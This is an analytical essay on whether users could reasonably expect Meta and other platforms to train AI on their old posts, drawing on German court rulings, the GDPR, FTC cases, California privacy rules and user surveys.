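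*Bundeskartellamt* is an imperfect match because it was largely about tracking people outside Facebook. Max Schrems of noyb did not address this difference when he asked how Meta could have a legitimate interest in taking all data for AI if it had none in targeted advertising, according to The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025). A language model, unlike an advertising system, doesn't need to identify people. Meta can stop using someone's profile for advertising on the day they object, though, but it can't take their posts out of a trained model. The Norwegian Consumer Council argued that a 27 May 2025 deadline for objections conflicted with Article 21 of the GDPR, which lets people object at any time.

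Pesch has written the most detailed criticism of the judgment. She argues that nobody knows enough about memorisation to share the judges' confidence, and that they overlooked that Llama is a general-purpose model which others may use for almost anything, including hiring decisions. The second criticism is partly unfair, because the judges did describe a stand-alone model available to everyone when they discussed expectations. But they were wrong to leave this out when they considered consequences, where they treated harm from the model's later use as too uncertain to count and as something people could challenge separately.

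Pesch also questions how the judges reached their decision. They gave weight to a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had published the night before the hearing, and to statements by a Meta manager that did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence. Two people who attended the hearing told her that the judges suggested Meta delay by two or three months or start with only one of the two platforms, and that Meta refused. By their account, the judges also seemed ready to find a breach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine data from their services. A day later they found none. Judges may change their minds, and one of Pesch's two sources was on the consumer organisation's side, but an overnight reversal is a reason not to treat the judgment as settling the question.

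Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the ruling "unbelievable", according to heise online. The Hamburg commissioner had more power to respond and, Pesch reports, announced at the hearing that he would open an urgent procedure to stop the training in Germany. On 27 May he dropped the plan, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

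### The best defence of the judgment

BDK Advokati defends the judgment as pragmatic. Its lawyers argue that the GDPR leaves considerable room for interpretation, and that how far it should restrain new technology depends largely on the interpreter's policy preferences. The argument is candid, but it gives no reason to agree to someone whose preferences differ.

A stronger defence starts from the opt-out. Judges who ask what someone would have expected in 2011 are guessing about a person who had never heard of generative AI. An objection form in 2025 lets people answer for themselves, now that they know what the use is. Some users don't mind if Meta trains on their holiday photos, and some do. A rule that excluded every old post would treat both groups as if they minded, whereas an opt-out lets each person decide. On this view, the posting rule is useful for identifying who needs to be asked,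 but it is a bad way to decide whether their posts can be used. The law firm Freshfields (2025) also points out that Meta improved its safeguards during the pause.

The strength of this defence depends on how many people saw the question, and surveys offer some evidence about that. The defence also assumes that silence means agreement, although a user who never opened the email is as silent as one who read it and didn't mind. And it doesn't cover the friend on the quay, whom nobody asked. Judges who took the defence seriously would still have had to exclude old photos of other people, or at least require Meta to show that it could find and remove them on request.

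The GDPR generally bans the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality, with an exception for what people have manifestly made public about themselves. That exception can't cover what others post about them. Drawing on an earlier ruling about search engines, the judges held that in this case the ban would apply only after the person concerned had asked Meta to remove the data. They were unsure of this, and wrote that a referral to the Court of Justice would be a matter for full proceedings. A lawyer who welcomed the judgment told heise online that parts of the reasoning were quite surprising, and that it was unclear whether the Court would support it.

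### Schleswig and the cases that followed

The law firm Loschelder (2025) notes that the Cologne judgment is final for the urgent application. The judgment does not prevent a full trial, in which judges could hear experts and ask the Court of Justice for guidance.

A second attempt to get an urgent order against the training failed because it came too late. SOMI, a Dutch foundation that brings cases for consumers, applied to the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) on 27 June 2025, a month after Meta had begun. The judges dismissed the application on 12 August for lack of urgency. German courts generally expect applicants for urgent orders to apply within about a month of learning of the threat. The judges counted from 14 April, when Meta announced the training, 74 days before SOMI applied. They also pointed out that a SOMI board member had received Meta's messages.

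The judges thus applied something like a notice rule to the complainants. The month, counted from 14 April, ran out almost two weeks before the training started, so an organisation that waited to see what Meta did was too late. Pesch calls it unusual at best to reject a complaint about a continuing breach because someone could have complained earlier about a future one. She adds that Meta's information had kept changing.

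In remarks that did not decide the case, the Schleswig judges disagreed with their colleagues in Cologne about sensitive data. They thought that Meta was very probably breaking the law where users had posted such data about people without accounts, because legitimate interest cannot override the ban on processing it. They added that, unlike with a search engine, not everyone affected can find out whether a training set contains their data. Tar (2025) reported in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case* that Meta denied any breach and that SOMI promised to continue.

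SOMI has begun full proceedings. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that in February SOMI announced a collective action in Germany, seeking damages for users whose data Meta used for AI training. Judges in that case will not be able to avoid the merits by citing a missed deadline for urgent relief, so they may have to decide which date counts. The Cologne consumer organisation does not appear to have begun full proceedings, and there seems to have been no referral to the Court of Justice.

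noyb has been slower than its statements suggested. In May 2025 Schrems raised the possibility of a claim for about 500 euros for each of more than 400 million European users, which would come to some 200 billion euros. In November 2026 the list of collective actions that noyb publishes still showed an injunction against Meta over AI training as "planned", with no court and no filing date.

The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) describes a proposed US federal class action, from September, over millions of photographs that Meta allegedly took from the two platforms without consent. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta has asked a judge to dismiss a proposed class action in Illinois over users' facial data. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photos,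 and that having a financial services subsidiary exempts it from the state's biometric privacy law. The 2008 law requires companies to obtain written consent before they collect face scans. If it applies, the judge will not need to consider what users expected or when they expected it.

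## Whether a changed policy can change what users expect

Under a notice rule, Meta's April 2025 emails would have made training on the 2011 ferry photo expected. The Cologne judges did not go that far, but they allowed the training partly because Meta had told users about it and offered an opt-out. Companies usually announce a new practice by rewriting their privacy policy. A rewritten policy can reasonably affect what people expect for later posts, because they can consider it when choosing an audience. It is much harder to defend letting the policy affect expectations for posts they published years earlier.

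### What a company's own words do

People may believe what a company says about its own practices, and American judges have held companies to those statements. In *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered a claim that Facebook had used plug-ins on some seven million websites to track users' browsing after they logged out. A Facebook help page had told users that the company would not receive information about their browsing if they logged out.

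To win under California law, the users needed a reasonable expectation of privacy and a highly offensive intrusion. The judges found it plausible that Facebook had "set an expectation" that it wouldn't collect the data, though the case was at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The amount and sensitivity of the data also influenced them. Larkin, writing for a Berkeley law journal, adds that Facebook's data policy was not a contract, because the company used it to give information, not make commitments. A company can therefore create an expectation without making a legally binding promise.

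A company may not be able to lower users' expectations as easily as it can raise them. People act on a stated limit, for example by logging out before they look up an illness, and are harmed if the company breaks it. Nobody relies in that way on a statement that the company may do more. The company also writes both kinds of statement, so a judge has good reason to hold it to its limits and give less weight to the freedoms it claims. The EDPB similarly holds that a notice alone doesn't make a use expected.

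### The FTC and data already collected

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A company deceives people if it misleads them about something likely to affect their choices. It treats them unfairly if it causes substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC says it first applied these rules to a rewritten privacy policy in 2004.

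The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) was against the company that sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. Gateway had promised parents that it would not sell, rent or lend their personal information without explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting out their names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with the age range and sex of their children. In June it replaced the promise with a statement that it might share customers' details and gave an address where parents could write to object, but it did nothing else to alert them. The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived parents and, separately, that applying the new policy to information it had already collected was unfair.

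Gateway agreed to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. It also agreed to apply future material changes in its policy to older data only with each person's express opt-in consent, as the FTC explained in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004).

Gateway had warned parents in its original policy that its practices might change, and had promised them an opt-out if they did. A careful reader in 2001 could have predicted a change, and the revised policy did include an opt-out, but the FTC still insisted on consent for the older data. Gateway is an easy case, though, because it broke its promise before it changed the policy and did not tell anyone about the change.

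Facebook, as Meta was then called, told its users when it changed their privacy settings in December 2009. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012), the change made friend lists, profile pictures and some other details public, even for users who had restricted them. About 586,000 people had used one of the old settings to keep their profile information away from apps that their friends used. Every user had to click through a notice of several pages, in which Facebook promised "more control". The FTC alleged that Facebook did not adequately explain that the change would override users' earlier choices, and so had applied it retroactively without their informed consent.

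Under the settlement, which the FTC made final in July 2012, Facebook had to get a user's express consent before sharing information with third parties beyond what the user's settings allowed, and had to explain that sharing separately from its privacy policy. This applied only to information the user had restricted, so it did not limit the sharing of a holiday photo posted publicly, or Facebook's own use of it.

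In February 2024 FTC staff warned that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. They added that a business that collects data under one set of privacy commitments cannot unilaterally abandon them.

The FTC's position is persuasive where a company has broken a promise, but it is less useful for most old posts. Facebook promised nothing about generative AI in 2011. The nearest thing to a commitment came in February 2009, after Facebook changed its terms so that it could use anything people uploaded for any purpose, even after they left. According to EPIC, a privacy group that had been preparing a complaint, Facebook returned to its previous terms after protests. Someone who followed the dispute had some reason to think that Facebook had given up the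 claim, but returning to the old terms was not a promise about every later use.

The staff warning was also about quiet changes. That fits X better than Meta, which emailed its users. Gateway and Facebook both settled, so neither case required a judge to decide whether an openly announced change with an opt-out would have been fair.

### California's five factors

California regulates expectations more directly. Under section 7002 of its privacy regulations, published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, or CPPA (2026), a business may use personal information for purposes that people could reasonably expect. It may also use it for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Five factors determine what people could expect:

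- their relationship with the business
- the type, nature and amount of information
- where the information came from and how the business collected it
- how specific, explicit, prominent and clear the business's disclosures were
- how obvious it was that other companies were involved

The CPPA gives examples of reasonable expectations. Users of a flashlight app would not expect it to collect their location. Someone who gives a business information to use one product may not expect the business to use it for a different product. The second example fairly describes what Meta did when it trained Llama on Facebook posts.

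A business that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must start from what people could reasonably expect when it collected the data. It then considers the new purpose and how strongly that purpose is linked to those expectations. The CPPA's example of a weak link is a business that stores people's files in the cloud and uses them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. If the new purpose fails the test, the business needs consent. It must also issue a new notice, but the notice does not replace the test, so a company can't make a new use of an old photo expected by publishing a better policy in 2026.

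In effect, California has written the posting rule into its regulations. But according to a California Legislature bill digest, the state's privacy law excludes information that a business reasonably believes a person made available to the general public. A Californian who posted the ferry photo in 2011 could rely on section 7002 if they had shared it only with friends, but probably not if they had made it public. The friend on the quay has a better argument than the account holder, because the friend never made the photo public.

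### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

EU law has a similar rule, called purpose limitation, that also covers public posts. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes and must not process it further in ways incompatible with them. If the company wants to use the data for something else without consent or a law that permits it, Article 6(4) requires it to consider the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards.

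The link is weak for the ferry photo. Facebook stored it in 2011 to show it to people, and in 2025 Meta used it to build a model that other companies can download. Meta could answer that it has always used data to improve its products, but the Cologne judges held that AI training goes far beyond general improvements.

The context of collection is more favourable to Meta, because the account holder chose a wide audience. The photo also contains nothing the GDPR treats as sensitive. The likely consequences for any one person are small, though nobody can reverse the training. Meta can cite its filters and objection form as safeguards, but it left faces visible. On balance, training on the public photo looks incompatible with the original purpose, though a regulator could reasonably disagree. It would be hard to disagree if the person had shown the photo only to friends, because a model might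 reproduce something strangers had never been able to see, but Meta left restricted posts out of its training.

Article 6(4) does not list notice among its five considerations. Under Article 13, a company must inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose, but informing them doesn't make the purpose compatible. A regulator can, however, count an opt-out as a safeguard. Read literally, the compatibility rule mostly doesn't apply to scrapers, because a company that copies a photo to train a model has no earlier purpose of its own.

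### The argument from silence

A company can also point to what its users did after the announcement:

1. The company told the user that it would train AI on their old posts.
2. The user could have objected or closed the account, and did neither.
3. Someone who knows about a use and stays has come to expect it.

The third premise is true if it is about what users predicted. A person who read Meta's email and kept the account probably did believe that Meta would train on the ferry photo. But the premise is false if it is about what Meta was entitled to do. Keeping the account doesn't show that the person agreed to the training, just as someone who stays on a street with many burglaries has only preferred staying to moving and has not agreed to be burgled.

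Silence can count as agreement. When the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to the minutes and nobody speaks, the minutes stand, because everyone present heard the question, understood it and could easily have objected. For many of Meta's users, at least one of these conditions did not hold.

Some users never read the message announcing a new policy. American judges often face this problem, because companies email customers new terms that send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that a company does not bind existing customers just by posting revised terms on its website, according to the law firm Fenwick (2007). Judges have since disagreed about whether emailing the terms is enough. Loeb & Loeb's *Addition of Arbitration Provision To Terms Not Binding Without Consumer's Clear Agreement* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a federal court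 refused to enforce an arbitration clause against members of the supermarket chain Safeway's rewards programme, although Safeway had emailed them and allowed 30 days to opt out.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in March 2026, in a case about Tile, which makes tags that help people find their keys. According to *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, the court held that an email from Tile gave two users sufficient notice of its new terms. One found the email in a spam folder months later and the other said she never saw it, but both kept using the service. In August the same court sided with an employee of the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher. The company had sent him four emails and given him 45 days to opt out, but could not show that he had opened any of the emails. The judges wrote that "silence alone does not constitute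 assent", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Neither ruling is binding precedent.

A judge can have good reasons to bind someone who never opened an email, since otherwise people would gain by ignoring their messages. But those reasons are not enough for the argument from silence, because an email cannot change what someone expects, even in the sense of what they predict, if they have not seen it.

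### Dormant accounts and people without accounts

Other people have stopped using the service altogether. *Pierce v. Photobucket*, a proposed class action in Colorado, concerns a photo-hosting site that most users left after it introduced high fees in 2017. Photobucket kept their pictures, and in 2024 it emailed them to ask whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. Those who clicked on a link, even to delete an account, were shown new terms that included consent to extract biometric information from their photos for AI. Photobucket also claimed the right to sell that information unless people opted out within 45 days. The case closely resembles the CPPA's example of a weak link. The company denies having carried out the plan.

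The new terms required arbitration, so in March 2026 Judge Philip Brimmer decided which plaintiffs they bound. He did not decide whether the AI plan was lawful. The table follows the account in *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* (2026), also on Goldman's blog.

| Plaintiff | Last use of the site | Bound by the 2024 terms? | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce | 2014 | No | Leaving photos on a site is not "continued use" |
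| Cumming | 2013 or earlier | No | Leaving photos on a site is not using it |
| Ms Hughes | 2011 or earlier | Yes | Her 2006 terms advised her to check for changes, and she did not opt out |
| Mr Hughes | Never had an account, but appears in Ms Hughes's photos | No | He had not accepted any terms |

The judge was right about Pierce, Cumming and Mr Hughes. His decision about Ms Hughes is hard to accept, because hardly anyone checks the terms of a website they abandoned thirteen years earlier. Goldman points out that Pierce's terms also told him to review them regularly. Unlike Pierce, Ms Hughes had admitted receiving the emails, though she ignored them, and her terms were governed by California law, not Colorado law. Goldman finds neither difference persuasive.

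The judge ruled out damages and paused the whole case until Ms Hughes's arbitration ends. The plaintiffs can still seek an order against the AI plan, which matters more than damages to someone who wants their photos left alone.

Dead users are like Pierce, except that they can never log in to object. Unless a relative has access to the account, nobody can answer Meta's email, and it would be absurd to treat that silence as agreement.

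Another lawsuit about changed terms ended before a judge could consider it. In January 2025 a subscriber, Alessandro De La Torre, accused LinkedIn of sharing paying members' private messages with third parties for AI training. According to Claims Journal (2025), he alleged that LinkedIn revealed this only when it updated its privacy policy in September 2024, and that its new setting did not affect earlier training. He dropped the case after nine days. ITPro's *LinkedIn lawsuit over AI model training withdrawn* reports that he had accepted that LinkedIn did not share the messages.

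### The cost of leaving

The argument from silence is strongest for an active user who read the email and had a working objection form, and much weaker where the only way to refuse is to leave. When Instagram claimed new rights over pictures people had already uploaded, a court upheld its changed terms. The law firm CDAS's *Instagram Beats Attempt At Class Action Over Change In Terms Of Use* attributes this to reasonable advance notice and the chance to cancel before the change took effect. Another post on Goldman's blog, *Court Blesses Instagram’s Right to Unilaterally Amend Its User Agreement*, notes that the result might have been different for people who had already stopped using the service.

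The longer someone has had an account, the more they lose by cancelling it. After fifteen years, the person in Germany would lose touch with some friends and have to save thousands of pictures or lose them. FTC staff made a related point in 2024, warning that people may be unable to switch services easily once a company has attracted them with privacy commitments. The longer someone has used a service, the less their staying reveals about what they think of its new terms, and the longest-standing users have the most old posts.

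### The case for opt-outs

Defenders of opt-outs can accept most of these objections and still argue that requiring everyone's consent would be worse, without claiming that silence is agreement. Most people ignore questions about data, so a company that had to wait for consent would train on posts from a small, unusual minority. Its model might then work badly on most people's writing, particularly in smaller languages. Counting silence as refusal is also a guess, because many people who ignore the question don't care either way.

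This is a reasonable argument about public posts by active users. But it often includes the claim that asking everyone is impractical. That is true for scrapers, but Meta messaged its users about the plan anyway and could have included "yes" and "no" buttons. Its problem would have been that too few people said yes, which is a poor reason not to ask them.

An opt-out is therefore easier to defend as a safeguard for people who did not expect the training than as evidence that people expected it. Meta can see when each person last logged in, so it could easily protect more people by excluding every account whose owner had not returned since the notice. That would remove most dead and dormant users without Meta having to contact anyone, though it would also exclude some of Meta's oldest posts.

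## What surveys of users have found

The argument from silence works only for users who saw Meta's announcement, and noyb paid the Gallup Institute, a polling company, to find out how many had. In June 2025, soon after the training began, Gallup used its online panel to survey 1,000 people in Germany aged 16 or older who used Facebook or Instagram at least once a month. The table gives the questions and answers, translated from noyb's *Meta KI-Training* (2025).

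| Question | Who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Are you aware that Instagram and Facebook began a few days ago to use data from users in Europe to train AI? | All 1,000 | 73% had heard of it, 27% had not |
| Can you remember this notification in the Instagram app? | 665 Instagram users | 40% had seen and read it, 60% had not |
| Can you remember this email from Facebook? | 852 Facebook users | 39% had seen and read it, 61% had not |
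| What is your opinion of Instagram and Facebook using users' data to train AI? | All 1,000 | 7% wanted them to use their data, 66% did not, 27% did not care |

The sampling error for the whole group is about three percentage points either way. Seventy-six per cent of women opposed the training, compared with 55 per cent of men. Opposition was similar across age groups, ranging from 64 to 69 per cent.

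noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), the announcement of the results, contains two mistakes. It says that only 21 per cent of people aged 16 to 30 remember Meta informing them. That figure is for the email alone and comes from just 76 young Facebook users, while 40 per cent of Instagram users of the same age remembered the notification in the app. noyb also calculates that 68.5 million people in the EU never heard of the change. But 27 per cent of its 274 million users would be about 74 million, and Gallup surveyed nobody outside Germany.

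Gallup asked people what they knew after the training had started, what they remembered of the notices and what they wanted. It did not ask what they had expected when they posted, what they thought Meta was entitled to do, or whether they had filled in the objection form. The survey therefore does not show how many of the 66 per cent acted on their wishes.

The answers about the notices probably understate how many people saw them. Someone who noticed the email and deleted it unread had to choose "no", and so did someone who read it in April and forgot it by June. But people sometimes claim to recognise a message they have never seen. A pollster can estimate how often this happens by showing some participants an invented notice.

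Even so, the figures weaken the argument from silence. Of the 660 people who opposed the training, at most 148 did not use Facebook, so at least 512 Facebook users were opposed. About 520 of the 852 Facebook users surveyed did not remember reading the email. At least 180 of them, or one in five Facebook users, must therefore have both opposed the training and not remembered the email. Unless they learned of the right to object some other way, their failure to use it is no evidence of what they wanted.

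### From "unaware" to "no expectation"

noyb draws a legal conclusion from the first question. It argues that the 27 per cent who had not heard of the training had no reasonable expectation of it, which would weaken Meta's claim to a legitimate interest.

It is doubtful that people who had not heard of the training therefore did not expect it, even if an expectation is just a prediction. Gallup asked about something that had begun "a few days ago". A user could truthfully answer that this was news to them while having assumed for years that Meta trained AI on everything it had. This argument also helps Meta as much as noyb, because it implies that the 73 per cent of the sample who had heard of the training presumably did expect it.

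noyb's answer is that only 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their data. But a wish is not yet a claim on anyone else, as Basu's example of the teacher showed, and people can dislike something that a company is entitled to do. The legal test also asks what a reasonable person could expect. The Cologne judges set their date of 26 June 2024 without any survey, and on their approach a user who never read the news could still have had to expect the training.

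If judges look at what users expected on the day of training, the 73 per cent figure supports Meta. If they ask whether the company's notice reached people, the 39 and 40 per cent figures support noyb. If they look at the time of posting, the survey helps neither side, because answers given in June 2025 cannot show what respondents in Germany expected in 2011.

noyb makes a better point about the gap between the 73 per cent who knew and the 40 per cent or so who remembered a notice. It infers that Meta benefited from news coverage and public debate, to which noyb itself had contributed. A smaller company that sent the same messages could not count on headlines to make up for the people who didn't open them.

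### Earlier research on public posts

Academics were reusing public posts in their own research, so they studied how people felt about it years before AI training became an issue. *When research is the context*, by Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak, starts from earlier evidence that most Twitter users did not know researchers could use their tweets, and that about two-thirds wanted researchers to ask first.

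A July 2016 survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, covered 268 people with public Twitter accounts, nearly all in the United States. Of these, 61 per cent had not known that researchers studied tweets, and 65 per cent thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. But when asked whether they would opt out of all such research, only 29 per cent said yes, while 46 per cent said no and the rest said it would depend. So at least a third of the sample thought researchers ought to ask but would not have refused outright. Gallup could not have identified this group by asking what people wanted.

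Of the Twitter users, 21 per cent would be uncomfortable if researchers analysed one of their tweets along with millions of others, 49 per cent if researchers used their entire Twitter history, and 64 per cent if researchers used a public tweet they had since deleted. AI training resembles both the first case, which bothered people least, and the second, because a developer mixes each post with billions of others but may take everything a person has posted.

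Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak surveyed 350 American Facebook users in 2019 and 1,212 American users of Instagram, Reddit or dating apps in September 2020. Each participant read 35 vignettes, or short invented scenarios, in which researchers or others collected their data. A computer varied who was collecting it, what they took, why they wanted it and whether they told the person. Participants rated each use from 0 to 100 for how appropriate and how concerning it was. The method shows what affects people's judgments without requiring them to explain it, and it suits contextual integrity because the scenarios can vary the features of a flow of information one at a time.

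Consent affected ratings more than anything else on all three platforms. Compared with telling people afterwards, Reddit users rated a use about six points out of a hundred more appropriate if researchers asked beforehand, and about five points less appropriate if they never told people. On Instagram the differences were about three points and two points. Instagram users thought it less appropriate for others to use photos of them with friends than to use their hashtags, and Reddit users were warier about their full comment history than about single posts from throwaway accounts. These results suggest that people would object more to training on the ferry photo and on a fifteen-year archive, though each difference was only about three points.

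On average, Instagram users rated the uses 57 out of 100 for being appropriate and 70 for being concerning, so overall they found them both acceptable and worrying. Lawyers for Meta and for noyb could each cite part of this result to support their case.

None of these scenarios included AI training as a purpose. The closest purpose was improving users' experience, which participants judged more favourably than most other purposes. Meta could cite that result, but not to the Cologne court, which refused to treat AI training as ordinary product improvement.

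### Studies since chatbots became common

For *I Feel Like All of This Is Already Happening Anyways?* (2025), Lenhart and Shilton interviewed young adults who use TikTok and had them sort cards describing different uses of their data. The participants were surprised that researchers used TikTok data, but they confidently judged whether this was acceptable by comparing it with other digital surveillance they knew about, which Lenhart and Shilton call "context import".

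The title is not evidence that these young people had accepted such uses. Someone who says all of this is already happening is making a prediction, and may still object to the practice. It is also hard to say what anyone expects of a new technology, because people import expectations from other contexts. People who have never considered AI training can still give a pollster a quick answer based on what they know of advertising.

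*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each participant rated the appropriateness of 30 scenarios involving ChatGPT conversations, and the average score was 38 out of 100. One of the eight purposes in the scenarios was "training future AI models", which made no detectable difference to the ratings. Participants rated it within half a point of improving users' experience with AI. They were no more favourable to a hospital than to a big technology company.

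Participants rated a scenario about four points lower if they had not been told that their data was collected, but they rated being told almost the same as being asked for consent in advance. Meta could use this result to defend giving notice with an opt-out. That defence is weakened by the wording of the scenarios, which said only that the person had been asked for consent, not that they had given it. The result also may not apply to old posts, since 82 per cent of participants considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and on the whole participants found them more sensitive than social media posts.

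The more recent *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), by Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, describes interviews with 20 users of Mastodon and Bluesky, held between June and August 2026. Both are social networks that spread control over many servers or services instead of leaving it to one company. The title refers to one person's softened view of a feature that would summarise the posts in a feed. None of the seven interview scenarios was about training on posts, but several participants brought it up. One said that a fair way to get consent and pay for training data could change some of their opinions, and another wanted people to be able to signal whether AI systems may take in their posts.

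In the interviews, some participants changed their minds within an hour by thinking through examples. One who began with "AI bad!" later saw uses for it, while another kept much the same view but became clearer about it. A poll that asks one question may therefore record a first reaction rather than a settled expectation.

Researchers can avoid influencing people by studying what they write unprompted. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and collected about 575,000 that described harm or worry caused by AI. They point out that fears about unauthorised use of data never appear in a company's own product records. But people who are content rarely post about it, so the collection cannot show what share of users object. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and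 more highly educated than the public. A check of the search found that about three in ten of the posts the model selected did not belong.

### Artists and writers

People who make a living from their work have firmer views on AI training than people who post casually. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 visual artists, writers and programmers about consent, credit and payment. The paper describes training without any of these as a common complaint among creative workers. The queer and disabled fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) all agreed that nobody should train AI on copyrighted creative work without the creator's consent and payment. Most would refuse consent even if offered payment, because they also object to generative AI on other grounds.

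Larger surveys find more disagreement. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) includes answers from about 250 artists, of whom 61 per cent saw AI models as a threat to art workers and 46 per cent saw them as a positive development in art, so some must have held both views. 81 per cent thought developers should have to disclose in detail which images they use for training.

The artists mostly agreed that they were entitled to know about the training, but they agreed much less about payment. About a quarter wanted some share of revenue, 20 per cent would donate their work, and 22 per cent wanted no payment as long as nobody used the work for profit.

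These claims are about what developers should do, so they are closer to the legal question than Gallup's answers about wishes. However, they come from people whose livelihoods are at stake, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to everyone who has uploaded a picture. The researchers also asked what creators want now, whereas an illustrator who put a portfolio online in 2011 may well have hoped at the time that as many people as possible would copy it.

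### Before and after ChatGPT

Surveys from before and after November 2022 can show whether people become more accepting of AI as it spreads, as the circularity objection assumes. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, with quotas for age, gender and language region in both rounds. Respondents accepted AI less in the second round.

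Familiarity made the Swiss less welcoming of AI in ChatGPT's first nine months, which is good evidence against quick normalisation. Companies could not have relied on people warming to the new technology in that time. But the questions were about AI in general, not old posts, and resistance to a new technology can fade after ten years. The *Riley* surveys had the same weakness.

In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), a slight majority of American adults said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. If most people failed to foresee the pace of AI even while reading about it daily, probably few Facebook users foresaw it in 2011.

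### Why expectations are hard to measure

Hindsight distorts answers to questions about the past. If a pollster asked the person in Germany today whether they had expected AI training when they posted the ferry photo, the person would answer knowing that it had happened. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it, and people who are angry about it may exaggerate their surprise. Answers to questions about the present can be distorted too. Gallup told its participants that the training had started and then asked whether they were aware of it, which makes "yes" sound like the better-informed answer. The Twitter users were asked whether they had known about research on tweets only after they had answered a series of questions about it.

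Survey answers can make resignation look like acceptance. Gilbert and colleagues cite interviews in which people who felt they could not prevent researchers from using their posts tended to be ambivalent about it. The ChatGPT users rated the importance of privacy at 89 out of 100, but their confidence that their chats would stay private at only 40. A pollster who asked only whether they thought their chats would stay private would conclude that they expected little privacy, and a company could present that as consent. The 27 per cent who told Gallup that they did not care may include both people who are indifferent and people who have given up, since either could choose "I don't care".

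Small differences in wording can reverse a survey's result. Gallup offered "I want", "I do not want" and "I don't care", so someone who would tolerate training under certain conditions had no suitable answer. All About Cookies' *Most Internet Users Have Been Fooled by AI-Generated Content Online*, a survey by a consumer website, included the option of letting platforms train AI on users' posts with restrictions, and most people chose to allow it. This is a weak source, but it shows how a company could commission a poll that seems to contradict noyb's. The two results are compatible, because people can think platforms should be allowed to train on posts under certain conditions and still not want their own posts used. Gallup also asked about "data", which some participants may have taken to include the private messages that Meta had left out.

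The choice of participants also affects the results. People who join an online panel have agreed to give a survey company information about themselves, so they may worry less about their data than people who would never sign up. Users of Mastodon and Bluesky probably worry more than average, since many went there to escape large companies. The interviewers did not claim that their 20 participants were representative.

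noyb's interest in the result does not make Gallup's percentages wrong. It does affect what Gallup asked and how noyb described the answers, as the announcement shows. Meta, for its part, knows exactly how many people objected, and that count would be better evidence than any survey of how the opt-out worked.

### A design that could separate the dates

Some researchers recorded people's views around 2011, which can't be surveyed now. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) uses a January 2014 Pew Research Center survey of 607 American adults about privacy and surveillance, including how much control they felt they had over their data. A survey like this cannot include questions about generative AI, but it can show whether people already made claims general enough to cover it, such as a claim to decide who uses their information.

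The 2026 paper is about using survey answers to simulate people's privacy decisions. Asking a simulated person from 2014 about AI training would reintroduce hindsight, because a language model trained on recent text contains information about later events.

A new survey could make the date of the post one of the features that vary in a vignette, which none of the vignette studies above did. Participants might read about a holiday photo with a ferry caption, posted publicly in 2011, January 2023 or August 2024, which the platform used for AI training in 2025. A computer would choose the year at random and also vary whether the platform had emailed the account holder. Each participant would then answer two separate questions:

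1. When the person posted the photo, how likely would they have thought it that the platform would use it this way?
2. Was the platform entitled to use it this way without asking?

If the year changed people's predictions (the first question) but not their claims (the second), judges would not need to identify the day on which AI training became foreseeable to find out what users think they are owed. If the year changed both, the posting rule would match how people judge old posts. Half the participants should answer before reading any explanation of AI training and half afterwards, so that researchers can measure how much the explanation changes the answers, a problem Kugler and Strahilevitz also faced.

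Researchers could also show participants their own posts, picking one at random from each period of a person's archive and asking who they had thought would see it and what they would have said if a stranger had copied it. A real post should bring back more of the circumstances than a general question about 2011. Hindsight would still affect the answers, so researchers would need to check them against what people wrote at the time. Rowe and colleagues' method could help with this if applied to posts from 2011 about Facebook and its terms, although people who complained about terms of service in 2011 were not typical users.

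Survey samples should include people who have no account. Instagram users in the 2020 survey judged the use of photos of themselves with friends, but nobody asked the friends, who may have a different view.

For posts written from now on, researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by asking about their expectations in advance. *Ctrl-Shift* (2021) offers a model. It measured American attitudes to government and health uses of data in June 2019, May and June 2020, and June 2021, with 6,676 responses in total. Because the first round came before the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers didn't need people to recall their earlier attitudes.

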